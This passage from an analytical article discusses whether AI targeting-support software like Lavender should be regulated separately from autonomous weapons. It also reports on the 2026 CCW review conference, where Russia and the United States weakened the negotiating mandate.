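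Lavender falls outside the definition because it is not part of a weapon and because an officer decides on each target and when to attack. The definition sets no minimum for how much the officer must know or how long the decision must take, so nominal approval is enough to keep a strike outside it. The expert group asked for measures against automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. A treaty built on this definition would therefore not have changed the 20-second checks that +972's sources described.

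Extending the treaty to all software that helps with targeting would instead make it too broad. It would cover databases of phone numbers, digital maps, programs that schedule aircraft and calculators that predict where a shell will land. It could also restrict software that protects civilians, such as a program that warns officers when a building has changed use, as the school in Minab had.

### The case for separate rules on decision support

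Separate rules could govern how officers use the software instead of defining a forbidden kind of program. They might require an analyst to find evidence outside the system before approving a name, and require the army to log how long each approval took and how often analysts refused. SIPRI's finding that the two technologies need different safeguards supports this approach. Governments that cannot agree on armed machines are also unlikely to agree more quickly if they add intelligence databases to the treaty talks.

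States agreed in 2019 that legal reviews of new weapons apply to autonomous ones. In *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Mei Ching Liu proposes extending these reviews to any software that armies could use for targeting. Liu also wants companies and warring parties to disclose more about such software.

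Liu also acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce. An army could reprogram the same software to search for missing people or organise aid deliveries, so reviewers would have to judge uses that may change from week to week. Israel is not a party to the protocol that requires the reviews. It has conducted some voluntarily, but it is unclear whether they covered the Gospel or Lavender.

The main danger of separate rules is that an army could move a system from the strict category to the lenient one by adding a button. Liu's borderline example is Fire Weaver, an Israeli system that passes targets from sensors to weapons and picks the most suitable weapon within seconds. The military has implied that people stay in the loop, but Liu thinks its design lets it engage targets autonomously.

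Treaty drafters could reduce this danger without regulating every military database. They could say that a person has decided on a target only if that person had the evidence, time and freedom to refuse. A weapon whose operator merely confirms whatever appears on the screen would then count as autonomous. Lavender would still need its own rules, because it isn't connected to a weapon.

### The Seventh Review Conference

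Support for a treaty grew during 2026. The number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 in one week in March, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The number in favour had hardly changed since late 2023, when the ICRC counted 164 states behind an Austrian-led resolution, but that resolution stressed the need to act rather than calling for negotiations.

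Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November with three proposals for the expert group's next task. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee.

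| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

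The American paper argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomy could reduce danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. This reverses the argument for a preemptive ban by requiring critics to prove harm first. The United States weakened its point about speed by proposing to take until the end of 2029 to produce the first version, though a protocol would also need time for ratification.

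According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. A majority still backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave ground on the text. On Friday the "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and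 "prohibitions and restrictions" had been dropped.

Under the final document, the expert group is to write an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether to adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group meets on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair reports on progress to the CCW's annual meeting that November, and the group submits its report to the 2028 meeting. It must adopt that report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol.

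Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The claim has some merit, because the group previously had only to list elements for an instrument and now has to write one. The conference also endorsed the September list, which says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that armies should limit the targets, area and duration of an autonomous weapon's use.

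Campaigners saw much less in the agreement. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Elke Schwarz thought it cast doubt on whether the CCW could still work as a place to negotiate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It had called an earlier draft of the September list a sufficient basis for starting talks, but later pointed out that the experts had restated general principles without agreeing on what to ban. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

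Even the agreed list may commit states to less than it seems. In September Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, said it would accept the list only as a restatement of existing duties. It did not read the references to human control as requiring constant direct control of a weapon, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to look outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. A majority could then write a treaty without a Russian or American veto. 日本時事新聞 objects that China, North Korea and Russia would probably stay out, so Japan would accept limits that its armed neighbours did not. Supporters can reply that waiting for those countries gives them control over everyone else's rules. But a treaty without the opponents would not bind Russia, which built the drone that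 hit Zaporizhzhia, or the United States, where the company that designed the drone's computer is based.
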